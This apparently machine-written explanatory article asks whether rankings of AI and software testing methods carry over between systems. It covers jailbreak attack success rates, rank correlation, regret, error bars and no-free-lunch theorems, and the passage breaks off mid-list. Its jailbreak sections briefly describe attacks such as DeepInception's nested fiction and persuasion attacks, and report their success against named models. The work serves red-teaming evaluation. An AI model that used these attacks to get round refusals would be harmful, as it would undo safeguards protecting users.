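# Do Rankings of AI Testing Methods Hold from One System to Another?

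## What a ranking of testing methods is, and how its transfer is measured

A testing method is a procedure for exposing a system's failures, either by producing or selecting inputs for the system or by inspecting it directly. Examples include unit-test generators for ordinary software, search algorithms that steer a simulated car towards a collision, and jailbreak attacks, which reword or wrap a request so that a language model answers it despite being trained to refuse. Researchers usually recommend a method because it exposed more failures than other methods on some set of systems. Rank transfer is how closely the order of methods on one system matches their order on another.

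Suppose a team can afford to run one or two attacks properly on a new language model before release, and has a published table that ranks eight attacks on last year's models. The table is direct evidence only about those older models, so it helps the team choose only to the extent that the ranking holds for the new one. Anyone with results for the same methods on more than one system can measure how well the ranking carries over between them.

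### Four questions about one table

Such results fit naturally in a grid with a row for each method and a column for each system under test. The system under test is the whole program, model or deployed product, including any filters around it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also count the configuration, such as the system prompt and sampling temperature, as part of the system, because the same model can respond differently under other settings.

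Each cell of the grid holds a score. For jailbreak attacks the usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right].$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful test requests, and $y_{it}$ is the system's response on attempt $t$. $J$ is the judge, the rule, classifier or model that determines whether a response counts as a success. $K_i$ is the number of attempts, which the budget limits. A budget can also limit queries or computing time. Each request counts once, so an attack that succeeds on the fiftieth attempt scores the same as one that succeeds on the first. Changing the judge or budget can reorder the attacks even on the same model, so a comparison between systems must keep both fixed.

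Here is an invented grid, with 50 requests behind every cell.

| Method | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 28% |
| B | 52% | 44% |
| C | 32% | 18% |
| D | 12% | 6% |

People ask at least four different things of a grid like this, often under the single word "transfer":

- *Do inputs carry over?* A particular prompt broke the old system. Does the same prompt break the new one? The grid does not show this, because each cell adds up many inputs.
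- *Do scores carry over?* This means reading along a row. Method A's score does not carry over, since it falls from 64% to 28%.
- *Does the order of methods carry over?* This means comparing the order down one column with the order down the other. It mostly does here, except that A and B change places.
- *Does the order of systems stay the same under another method?* This means comparing rows. Every method finds more failures in the old system, so the order of the two systems is stable.

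A team choosing an attack needs to know the order of the methods. If every score halved, the order would stay the same, and the published winner would still be the right choice.

Much of the literature on transfer concerns test inputs rather than rankings of methods. In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) look for existing test sets, made for other neural networks, that would expose the same types of fault in a new one. This would save the resources needed to generate new tests for every network. Their procedure holds out each known network in turn and checks whether a measure of similarity between networks predicts how well the test sets carry over. It then uses that measure to pick test sets for the new network. The procedure runs separately for each generation method, so it does not rank the methods. Likewise, a "transfer attack" in the jailbreak literature is an attack built on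 one model and used against another.

A ranking may not transfer between systems even when the inputs transfer well. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured both kinds of transfer on the same models. They pretrained one-billion-parameter language models on 25 training-data recipes, with three separate runs per recipe. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, which differed only in the order of the safety-training examples, for a total of 150 models. Each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier marked the refusals.

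When two of these models shared a data recipe but came from different pretraining runs, jailbreak success rates against them correlated at 0.81 across prompts. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, the other broke only about 7% less often, so by that standard the jailbreaks carried over well. Of the prompts, 1,212 combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, so the templates can also be ranked as methods. But the best template against one model was also the best against the other in just 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for models from the same pretraining run. Both findings can hold because, with 91 templates, the top one changes as soon as any other does slightly better.

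These models are small, and the classifier missed so many refusals that an audit lowered the mean success rate from 53% to 28%. When four of the models were labeled by hand, results on individual prompts still agreed more closely between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs.

### Reversals, changed gaps and ties

A reversal means that A beats B on one system and B beats A on another, by more than chance explains. Methods A and B in the invented grid may be an example. Method C leads D by 20 points on the old system and by 12 on the new one, so the gap changed but there is still no reason to switch from C to D.

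Whether the gap between two methods has changed can depend on the scale. If one method falls from 60% to 30% and the other from 20% to 10%, the gap halves in percentage points, but the ratio is still three to one. A reversal in the order of the two methods remains under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher.

Some columns have no meaningful order. If a system refuses nearly everything, every method scores close to 0%, and if it refuses almost nothing, every method scores close to 100%. Any order that remains may rest on one or two lucky requests. The same problem can affect only some of the methods in a column. When Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on 50 requests, three of the attacks scored exactly zero on Llama 2 under a judge that follows the published StrongREJECT scoring rules. On Vicuna, the same three scored 44%, 64% and 64%. Their tie on Llama 2 gave no information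 about how they would rank against one another, or against the other five, on a weaker model.

### Rank correlation

Kendall's tau is the most common measure of agreement between two rankings. Take every pair of methods. The pair is concordant if both systems put the same method ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ methods and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

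$\tau$ ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Four methods make six pairs, and in the invented grid the two rankings disagree only on the order of A and B, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

Ties need a correction, because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant and would drag tau towards zero. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, sets out Kendall's own solution, which amounts to

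$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{U_1 U_2}},$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the numbers of pairs that are not tied on the first and second system. Suppose C and D had both scored 0% on the new system. Four pairs would be concordant and one discordant, with six untied pairs on the old system and five on the new, so $\tau_b = 3/\sqrt{30} = 0.55$. If all the methods tie on a system, $U$ is zero and tau has no value. That is the right answer for a column with no order in it.

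Spearman's correlation works from the ranks themselves. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A and B have each moved one place, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.80$. Because the differences in rank are squared, one large drop counts for more than several small ones. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), a study of attacks on classifiers, uses this measure to test whether attack rankings generalise across datasets, across threat models and from ordinary to hardened models. Spearman and tau values can't be compared directly, since the same two columns in this example give a Spearman value of 0.80 and a tau of 0.67.

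Neither number means much with so few methods. Four methods have 24 possible orders, and four of those have a tau of 0.67 or higher with any given order. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree this closely one time in six.

A worse problem for the team with the new model is that tau gives every pair the same weight, so a swap at the top lowers tau as much as a swap at the bottom. If C and D had changed places instead of A and B, tau would still be 0.67, but the published winner would still be the best choice. With more methods, a change of winner can have little effect on tau. If the best of ten methods drops to third and the others stay in order, tau is 0.91, which is above the 0.9 that Vigna reports as the usual threshold for treating two rankings as equivalent.

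Vigna describes the opposite problem with two rankings of Wikipedia's pages, one by number of incoming links and the other by PageRank. They agree almost perfectly on the top 20, but their tau is only 0.75 because of noise among millions of obscure pages. Vigna proposes giving each pair a weight $w(i,j)$ that is larger for pairs near the top. For example, the weight could be the sum of the reciprocals of the two methods' ranks on the old system. The weighted tau is then 0.52 when A and B swap places and 0.81 when C and D do.

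### Selection regret

A more direct measure asks what the team loses by trusting the old table. Let $s(m, X)$ be method $m$'s score on system $X$, and let $m^*$ be the method with the highest score on the old system. Selection regret is

$$R = \max_m s(m, \text{new}) - s(m^*, \text{new}).$$

In the invented grid, $m^*$ is A, which scores 28% on the new system, while B scores 44%, so the regret is 16 points. If C and D had changed places instead, the regret would be zero, but tau would be the same.

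The idea is well established among researchers who choose between solvers for hard computational problems. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for that task, scores a selection by its distance from the best algorithm on the same problem and calls this distance a misclassification penalty. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) describes two yardsticks used in the field. The single best solver is the algorithm that does best across all the problems. The virtual best solver is an imaginary chooser that always picks the best algorithm for each problem. If systems take the place of problems and testing methods the place of algorithms, the single best method in the invented grid is B, which averages 48% over the two systems against A's 46%. A perfect chooser would take A for the old system and B for the new one and average 54%, so knowing which method suits which system adds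 six points over always using B.

*Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey, distinguishes choosing one algorithm for a whole set of problems from choosing one for each problem, and treats competition winners as answers to the first task. A published attack table is also an answer to the first task, but the team faces the second.

Points of regret are hard to compare between an easy system and a hard one, because losing 16 points out of a possible 44 is much more serious than losing 16 out of 98. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by measuring each attack on an image classifier against the combined best results of all the attacks on that classifier. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known result on every image. The scores are then averaged over several classifiers, because an attack tailored to one model can top the ranking there and do poorly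 elsewhere.

The same choice of attack can produce no regret on one system and a very large regret on another. Of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on Llama 2, the best under the StrongREJECT-style judge was DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction and scored 30%. It was also the best on Qwen3, so a team that chose it from the Llama 2 results would have had no regret there. On Vicuna it scored 32%, while an attack that uses persuasion techniques scored 100%, a regret of 68 points. Tau, corrected for ties, works out at 0.49 between Llama 2 and Qwen3 and −0.24 between Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks had unequal budgets, so these figures do not establish which attack is better, but a gap of 68 points on 50 requests is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

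### The interaction between method and system

Tau and regret compare two columns at a time. Analysis of variance takes the whole grid and splits each score into four parts:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}.$$

The grand mean is $\mu$. The method effect $\alpha_i$ is how much better method $i$ does than the average method across all systems, and the system effect $\beta_j$ is how much easier system $j$ is to break than the average system. The remainder, $\gamma_{ij}$, is the interaction, which is how much better or worse method $i$ does on system $j$ than we would expect from the method's overall strength and the system's overall weakness.

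In the invented grid, the mean is 32%, and the old system is 8 points easier than average. Method A averages 46%, so with no interaction it would score 54% on the old system. It actually scores 64%, so its interaction is +10 points. The interactions for B, C and D on the old system are −4, −1 and −5. On the new system, all four interactions have the opposite sign.

If every interaction were zero, the gap between any two methods would be the same on both systems, and their order could not change. A reversal therefore requires an interaction, and it must be large enough to outweigh the difference in the methods' general strength. The interaction between C and D is too small to reverse them. B is better than A by only 2 points on average, and the interaction moves the comparison by 14 points, in A's favour on the old system and in B's on the new, so their order reverses. Methods at the top of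 a published table are often close in general strength, which makes their order easy to reverse.

For the same reason, the overall size of the interaction can be a poor guide to whether a ranking holds across systems. In this grid, differences between methods make up 72% of the total variation (the sum of squared deviations from the mean), differences between systems 18% and the interaction only 10%, but the top-ranked method still changes with the system.

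Removing general effects can also reveal disagreement they hid. All the models that Chang and colleagues tested tended to refuse the plainest requests and to break under the strongest templates, so any two of them would agree to some extent. For each model, the team estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both, leaving what was specific to particular pairings of template and request. The correlation between models from the same pretraining run exceeded that between models from separate runs by 0.21 on the original scores and by 0.53 after the subtraction.

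An analysis with only one number in each cell cannot separate the interaction from measurement error, because $\gamma_{ij}$ includes both. Separating them requires results for individual requests or from repeated runs.

### How much of a reversal is noise

Every cell is an estimate. Another 50 requests of the same kind would have given another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent requests, and the usual 95% interval:

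$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

For a rate of 30% on 50 requests, the standard error is 6.5 points and the interval runs from 17% to 43%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests.

A difference between two methods is noisier still, because both scores contribute error: $\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$. A leads B by 12 points on the old system, and B leads A by 16 on the new one, each give or take 19. Both intervals include zero, so the invented grid doesn't establish the reversal that produced every striking number so far. Either method could be better on both systems. The clearest change in the grid is in A's lead over D, which falls from 52 points to 22. That drop of 30 points has a margin of 21, and A stays ahead of D on both systems.

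Accidental reversals are common with samples of 50 requests. If two methods have true success rates of 35% and 30% on both of two systems, and each method is tested on each system with a fresh sample of that size, their observed order will flip between the systems about a third of the time.

Miller recommends running both methods on the same requests and analysing the difference request by request, which takes little extra work. Requests that are easy for one method tend to be easy for the other, and this shared variation cancels out when the results are subtracted. If the two sets of results correlate at 0.5, the margins of 19 points shrink to about 14 on the old system and 13 on the new. B's lead on the new system would then exceed its margin, but A's lead on the old one still would not. Related requests widen the margins. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller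 found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. Jailbreak sets that wrap one request in many templates have the same structure.

The simple interval also breaks down on small samples, and worst near 0% and 100%. A method with no successes in 50 has a standard error of zero by the formula, as if its failure were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals of this kind held the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The error bars in *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, use the Wilson formula:

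$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p$ the observed rate and $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For no successes in 50 it gives a range from 0% to 7%.

Published rankings have this problem too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library, re-analyses one public comparison of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) has 250 results for each of seven models, and 7 of the 21 pairs did not differ significantly even without such a correction.

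An honest table would therefore print a range of ranks for each method. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, show how to get one. They write about models on a set of tasks, but the mathematics is the same for methods on a set of systems. Test each method against every rival, with a correction for the number of tests. A method's best possible rank is one place below all the rivals that are significantly better, and its worst is one place above all those that are significantly worse. Applied to the invented grid, with ordinary unpaired tests, this gives:

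| Method | Possible ranks, old system | Possible ranks, new system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| C | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| D | 4 | 3–4 |

Either A or B could be first on either system.

To tell whether reversals are real or just noise, we can compare a pair of different systems with a pair that is nearly the same. Chang and colleagues had such pairs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, a second model from the same pretraining run reversed that lead 2.2% of the time. This rate covers sampling error and the effect of reordering the safety-training examples. A model from a separate pretraining run on the same data reversed it 25.3% of the time, so most of those reversals must be real. Even leads above 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases between separate runs, against 0.05% within a run.

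They adjusted their correlations with an older correction. Noise in two sets of scores lowers the correlation between them, so without a correction a noisy benchmark looks like poor transfer. The correction divides the observed correlation $r$ by $\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$, where each $\rho$ is the reliability of one model's scores, meaning how well those scores would agree with a repeat of the same measurement. They estimated reliability by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. For example, an observed correlation of 0.72 between two systems with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 becomes 0.85.

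Neuhof and Benjamini extend their rank ranges to systems outside the grid, such as the team's new model. For each method, they sort the lower ends of its ranges across all the systems, sort the upper ends separately, and cut off a small share at each extreme. The resulting range covers the method's true rank on a new system with a guaranteed probability. Together, the shares they cut off cannot be smaller than $2/(N+1)$ for $N$ systems. Seven systems therefore allow at best a 75% guarantee, before any allowance for error in the individual ranges, and a 90% guarantee takes at least 19. The guarantee also holds only if the new system comes from the same population as the old ones, which is unlikely for a model whose developers trained it against last year's attacks.

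## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove about testing methods

The no-free-lunch theorems are results about search algorithms. Papers on software testing often cite them as a reason not to expect any testing method to be best. The theorems are correct, but they support that conclusion only if a team can assume nothing about the systems it will test, and real programs and models do not satisfy that premise.

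### The 1997 theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that look for a good score by trying inputs one at a time. Each choice can depend on all the scores so far. The set of inputs $X$ and the set of possible scores $Y$ are both finite. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every input a score, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible problems. The algorithm never tries the same input twice, or, if it does, the repeat does not count. Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of scores after $m$ inputs. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any such sequence,

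$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2).$$

If every possible problem has equal weight, each sequence of scores turns up equally often under any two algorithms. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both. Averaged over all problems, an algorithm that always climbs towards higher scores is no better at finding a high score than one that always descends. The theorem also covers algorithms that make random choices.

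In testing, $X$ is the set of inputs that a system accepts, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on input $x$ and 0 if it passes. $f(x)$ can also be a graded score, such as how close a simulated car came to a collision. A testing method is a rule for picking the next input from the results so far. The theorem does not cover methods that use a program's source code or a model's internal activations, because they get information about $f$ without running any inputs. It also does not account for running time, so two methods that need the same number of tests can still differ tenfold in running time.

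The proof rests on a symmetry that Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009) describe without using probability in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*. If each of four inputs can pass or fail, there are 16 possible systems and 16 possible sequences of four results. Anyone who knows the method can work out the system from the sequence. The method always starts with the same input, so the first result belongs to that input. That result determines the second input, so the second result can be matched to its input too, and so on. No two systems can therefore produce the same sequence, and since there are as many sequences as systems, each sequence occurs exactly once across the 16 systems. All methods produce the same 16 sequences and differ only in which system produces which sequence.

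### Four inputs in a row

Suppose a system has four inputs, arranged in a row, and fails on exactly two of them. The score is the number of tests a method needs to find its first failure. Until then every result is a pass, so there is nothing for the method to react to, and it amounts to a fixed order of inputs. (A method that makes random choices is a mixture of such orders.) Here are two orders on all six possible systems:

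| Failing inputs | Tests needed, order 2, 3, 1, 4 | Tests needed, order 1, 4, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 5/3 | 5/3 |

Any other order also averages 5/3. In general, when $n$ inputs fail, every method that never repeats an input needs an average of $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ tests to find the first failure. Igel and Toussaint (2004) give this formula in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*.

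Now suppose that the failing inputs are always next to each other, so only the first three rows are possible. The order that starts in the middle then needs 4/3 tests on average, while the order that starts at the ends needs 2. On the other three rows, these averages are swapped.

The two failing inputs only have to be neighbours more often than not for starting in the middle to be better on average. Let $q$ be the probability that they are neighbours, with the three neighbouring pairs equally likely and the other three pairs equally likely too. The middle-first order then needs $2 - 2q/3$ tests on average, and the ends-first order needs $4/3 + 2q/3$. These averages are equal only when $q$ is one half, which is its value when all six systems have equal weight.

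### Which sets of systems produce a tie

Swapping the labels of any two inputs in all six systems gives the same six systems in a different order. This is not true of the three systems with neighbouring failures. Swapping inputs 2 and 4 turns the system that fails on 1 and 2 into one that fails on 1 and 4, which is not among the three.

A set of functions $F$ is closed under permutation if, for every $f$ in $F$ and every rearrangement $\pi$ of the inputs, the rearranged function $f \circ \pi$ is also in $F$. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened the no-free-lunch theorem in 2001 by proving that all non-repeating methods have the same average over $F$, on every performance measure and after any number of tests, if and only if $F$ is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint restate this result in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (2003).

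Igel and Toussaint then counted how many sets are closed. A closed set that contains one pattern of failures must contain every other pattern with the same number of failures. With three inputs there are eight patterns, in four groups: one pattern with no failures, three with one, three with two, and one with three. A closed set includes or leaves out each group as a whole. That allows $2^4 - 1 = 15$ non-empty closed sets, out of $2^8 - 1 = 255$ non-empty sets altogether. The general fraction is

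$$\frac{2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}} - 1}{2^{|Y|^{|X|}} - 1}.$$

With four inputs and pass-or-fail scores it is 31 in 65,535, and with eight it is about 1 in $10^{74}$.

These tiny fractions describe sets chosen at random, and nobody chooses software that way, so the rare closed sets could be the ones that matter in practice, as Igel and Toussaint point out. Their better argument is that real inputs have neighbours, and scores usually vary only within limits between neighbours. Rearranging the inputs can make any two of them neighbours, so such a limit breaks closure. For example, if a slight change to a driving scenario can never move a car's safety score from the worst value to the best, the set of possible driving systems is not closed.

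Some systems are also more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint proved in their later paper that with unequal probabilities, the tie between methods holds if and only if any two functions with the same number of inputs at each score are equally likely. A team could therefore know that most systems fail on only a handful of inputs and still have no reason to prefer one method. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) likewise observes that knowing how many untested inputs have each score gives no reason to prefer one. The team needs information about where the failures are. In that paper, a search that moves from neighbour to neighbour beats a blind one, under certain conditions, if neighbouring inputs have similar scores.

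Even when methods do not tie, the difference between them may matter very little, which is why Igel and Toussaint call it a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. Their proof relies on an artificial performance measure that awards 1 for one exact sequence of results over the whole input space and 0 for anything else. If two rearrangements of a system are not equally likely, some two methods must differ on this measure, but no tester would use it. The methods may still tie on a sensible measure. When failures are neighbours, for example, testing in the order 3, 2, 4, 1 takes 4/3 tests on average, the same as 2, 3, 1, 4.

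### Does it follow that no testing method is best?

All testing methods are equal on average only if failures are spread over the inputs without any pattern. Failures in real systems do have patterns, so the theorems don't support the usual inference that no method can be best for them.

A program that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and writing down a typical pattern of passes and failures over them would take about half a gigabyte. A program of a few kilobytes can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. It handles long runs of inputs with the same few lines of code, so a mistake in one line tends to affect many related inputs.

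Chang and colleagues found a strong correlation between separately pretrained language models, which is direct evidence that failures follow a pattern. Without a pattern, the prompts that broke one model would be no more likely than others to break the next, and the expected correlation would be zero. When a new model is as similar to an old one as theirs were to each other, it makes sense to start testing with the prompts that broke the old one.

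The theorem does apply in some realistic cases. Suppose someone has hidden a trigger that makes a program fail on a single 32-bit value, and every value is equally likely to be the trigger. The set of possible programs is then closed under permutation, so every method that only runs inputs and never repeats one needs about 2.1 billion tests on average. These methods therefore have no ranking to transfer to another system. The result doesn't cover reading the source code, which might reveal the trigger in a minute.

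Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems have structure, but argue that this alone cannot justify choosing a particular algorithm, because someone must know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) supports this argument with a version of the theorem that averages over all probability distributions of problems instead of over all problems. Algorithms still tie under this average. The two orders in the four-input example also tie if a tester is sure that failures follow some pattern but considers every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average value of $q$ is then one half, and both orders need 5/3 tests on average.

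So any claim that one order is better is also a claim about the systems. Anyone who recommends 2, 3, 1, 4 over 1, 4, 2, 3 is assuming that failing inputs are neighbours more than half the time. Results from old systems are evidence about $q$. They help with a new system to the extent that its failures follow the same pattern, and no theorem can settle whether they do.

The theorem guarantees that reversals exist among all possible functions, but those functions may be very odd. In *Searching for a Practical Evidence of the No Free Lunch Theorems*, Oltean (2021) used an evolutionary algorithm to look for functions on which one chosen search algorithm beats another. When a function could be any table of 65,536 values, Oltean found examples in both directions for every pair of 16 algorithms, including random search. When the functions had to be short formulas, only four of six attempts succeeded.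 The other two found nothing better than a constant function, on which the algorithms tie. Reversals were therefore harder to find among simple functions, though the evolutionary algorithm ran for only ten generations, so formulas that would have made the other two attempts succeed may still exist.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can also differ in how their wins and losses are distributed. Wolpert and Macready note that one could beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a narrow margin on many. A team worried about missing a serious failure could therefore reasonably prefer one of two testing methods that tie on average.

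### Rankings that hold on every system

Some testing methods can be ranked without assuming where the failures are. In the four-input example, a tester who picks inputs at random needs two tests on average to find a failure if repeats are allowed, and 5/3 if they are not. These averages are the same for each of the six systems, so the ranking of the two methods holds for all of them. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not count repeated tests. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows more generally that algorithms which revisit inputs break the theorem's conditions. Repeats can be useful in practice, because a language model that samples its responses may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

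In *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods*, Frankl and Weyuker (1993) looked for guarantees of this kind among test criteria. A criterion divides a program's inputs into groups, which may overlap, and requires a test from each. Branch coverage, for instance, has a group for every branch in the code, containing the inputs that make the program take that branch. One criterion subsumes another if every set of tests that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

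Frankl and Weyuker proved that a stricter criterion is not guaranteed to find more faults than a criterion it subsumes. In the example with four inputs, "test input 1 or input 2" subsumes "test any one of the four". If only inputs 3 and 4 fail, a random test that meets the looser criterion finds a failure half the time, while one that meets the stricter criterion never does.

They found a stronger relation that does give a guarantee, and called it "properly covers". Each group in the weaker criterion must be a union of groups in the stronger one, and no group in the stronger criterion may serve twice. Suppose that testers pick one input at random from each group. If group $i$ has $d_i$ inputs, of which $m_i$ fail, the probability of finding at least one failure is

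$$1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{m_i}{d_i}\right).$$

For every program, a criterion that properly covers another is at least as likely to find a failure as the one it covers. For example, "one test from inputs 1 and 2, and one from inputs 3 and 4" properly covers "one test from all four inputs". The first criterion is certain to find a failure if inputs 3 and 4 fail, and has a 3/4 chance if inputs 2 and 3 fail. The second has a 1/2 chance in both cases.

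The guarantee requires more tests, because a criterion that properly covers another always has more groups. With the same number of tests, the advantage can disappear. Picking two different inputs at random from the four finds a failure with probability 5/6, whichever two inputs fail. The criterion with two groups also averages 5/6 over the six systems. It does better than random picking when inputs 1 and 2 fail or inputs 3 and 4 fail, and worse in the other four cases.

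Subsumption does give a guarantee when testers generate tests without regard to the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. The stricter criterion can then only prolong testing, so here too testers find more faults only because they run more tests.

### Better formulas, but no best one

Fault localisation uses test results to find the faulty line in a program. Its theory shows that methods can differ in quality even when none is best. The usual approach scores each statement with a formula based on four counts: the numbers of failing and passing tests that executed it, and the numbers of each that did not. Developers then inspect the statements in order of score.

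*No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow* (Yoo, Xie and colleagues, 2014) defines one formula as better than another if, for any program, fault and tests, the developer never has to inspect more code with it than with the other before reaching the fault. The proofs assume that the program has a single fault, that every failure comes from executing that fault, that each test behaves the same way every time it runs, and that at least one test passes and one fails.

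Under these assumptions, every failing test must have executed the faulty statement, so a statement that at least one failing test skipped cannot be the faulty one. A formula that can rank such a statement level with or above one that might be faulty can make developers read code unnecessarily. Moving all the skipped statements to the bottom of the ranking makes the formula strictly better. The well-known Tarantula formula has this defect, so developers who want to read less code have no reason to choose it over the corrected version.

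The statements that every failing test executed are harder to put in order. Within one program and set of tests, they differ only in how many passing tests executed them. The formula Naish1 ranks a statement higher if fewer passing tests executed it, while Binary ranks them all equally. For any two formulas that handle such statements differently, Yoo and colleagues show how to build, for each formula, a set of tests on which it does better than the other, so no formula can be better than all the rest.

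The choice between Naish1 and Binary comes down to an assumption about the fault. *A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) supposes that a test which executes the faulty statement fails with probability $p$. If all $F$ failing tests executed a statement, and so did $e_p$ passing ones, the probability of those results if that statement is the culprit is

$$p^{F}(1-p)^{e_p}.$$

This shrinks as $e_p$ grows, which gives the Naish1 ranking. As $p$ approaches zero, passing tests stop counting against a statement and the ranking becomes Binary. A programmer who knows that a fault rarely causes a failure therefore has reason to give passing tests less weight.

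Even a proof that one formula is better than another applies only to the performance measure used in the proof. Yoo and colleagues note that the Jaccard formula is provably worse than Naish2 at leading a developer to the fault, but led to more patches when an automated repair tool used the scores to select statements to change. Jaccard's scores separated the faulty statement more sharply from the others, and the tool used the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Yoo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for a single best formula and design formulas for particular projects or types of fault.

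### How software-testing papers use the theorems

Papers on search-based testing, which uses optimisation algorithms to generate tests, sometimes draw a similar conclusion from the 1997 theorem. Porres, Rexha and Lafond (2021), in *Online GANs for Automatic Performance Testing*, take it to mean that researchers must customise and tune a search method for each application. The theorem does not prove this, because tuning helps only if the application has a pattern to exploit, and one tuned method could work for many applications that share the same pattern.

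Their own experiment shows that results on a real system can be far from the theorem's average. They looked for settings of a circuit board that made its processor draw at least 6 watts, and 4,736 of the 479,600 possible settings did. Averaged over all rearrangements of those settings, any non-repeating method would find about two of them in 200 tests. The methods that used neural networks to learn from earlier results found many in the same number of tests, presumably because similar settings draw similar amounts of power.

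In *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023) make the more modest claim that the theorems are a reason to be cautious about expecting one technique to beat all others on every kind of program with the same computing resources. The caution is sensible, but the theorems support it only weakly because they do not show that the best technique changes among programs people actually write.

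People who doubt that the theorems matter in practice mostly write about optimisation in general. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch*, many researchers have concluded that the results have little practical consequence because realistic sets of problems are very unlikely to be closed under permutation. Rowe and colleagues object to stating the theorem in terms of probability. They treat it as a fact about symmetry, that rearranging the inputs of a problem has the same effect on the results as rearranging the choices of the algorithm. Under this interpretation, the theorem implies nothing about which systems a tester is likely to meet.

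Neelofar and colleagues' own measurements better support their caution. They found that test generators with similar average coverage had different strengths across more than a thousand Java classes.

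## Which program features decide the best test generator

A unit test runs one small piece of a program, such as a single Java class, and checks the result. Test generators write these tests automatically, and researchers usually compare generators by branch coverage, the share of branches that the tests make the program take. A branch is one of the two ways a program can go at a condition such as an `if` statement. Tests cannot find a bug in code they never run, so coverage is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for finding bugs.

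### How a search writes a test

If a piece of code runs only when a 32-bit number $x$ equals 42, reaching it by picking values at random would take billions of attempts on average. A search needs far fewer because it measures how close each attempt came. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, use this example to explain that measure, called branch distance, which here is $d(x) = |x - 42|$. If the condition is nested inside others, the generator also counts how many of those the test failed to get past.

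A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random tests, each a short sequence of calls that creates an object and uses its methods. It runs the tests, scores them by their distance from uncovered branches, and copies those with better scores. It then changes the copies through mutation, which alters a value or adds or removes a call, and crossover, which joins part of one test to part of another. The algorithm repeats this cycle with the new tests until time runs out. For example, if a branch requires $x = 42$, mutating a test from $x = 50$ to $x = 46$ halves the distance, so later rounds build on the mutated copy and soon reach 42.

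The six techniques that Neelofar and colleagues compared differ mainly in how they divide their effort among branches:

- *Random testing* generates tests at random and keeps any that cover a new branch.
- *The single-objective genetic algorithm* runs a separate search for each branch and splits the time equally among them.
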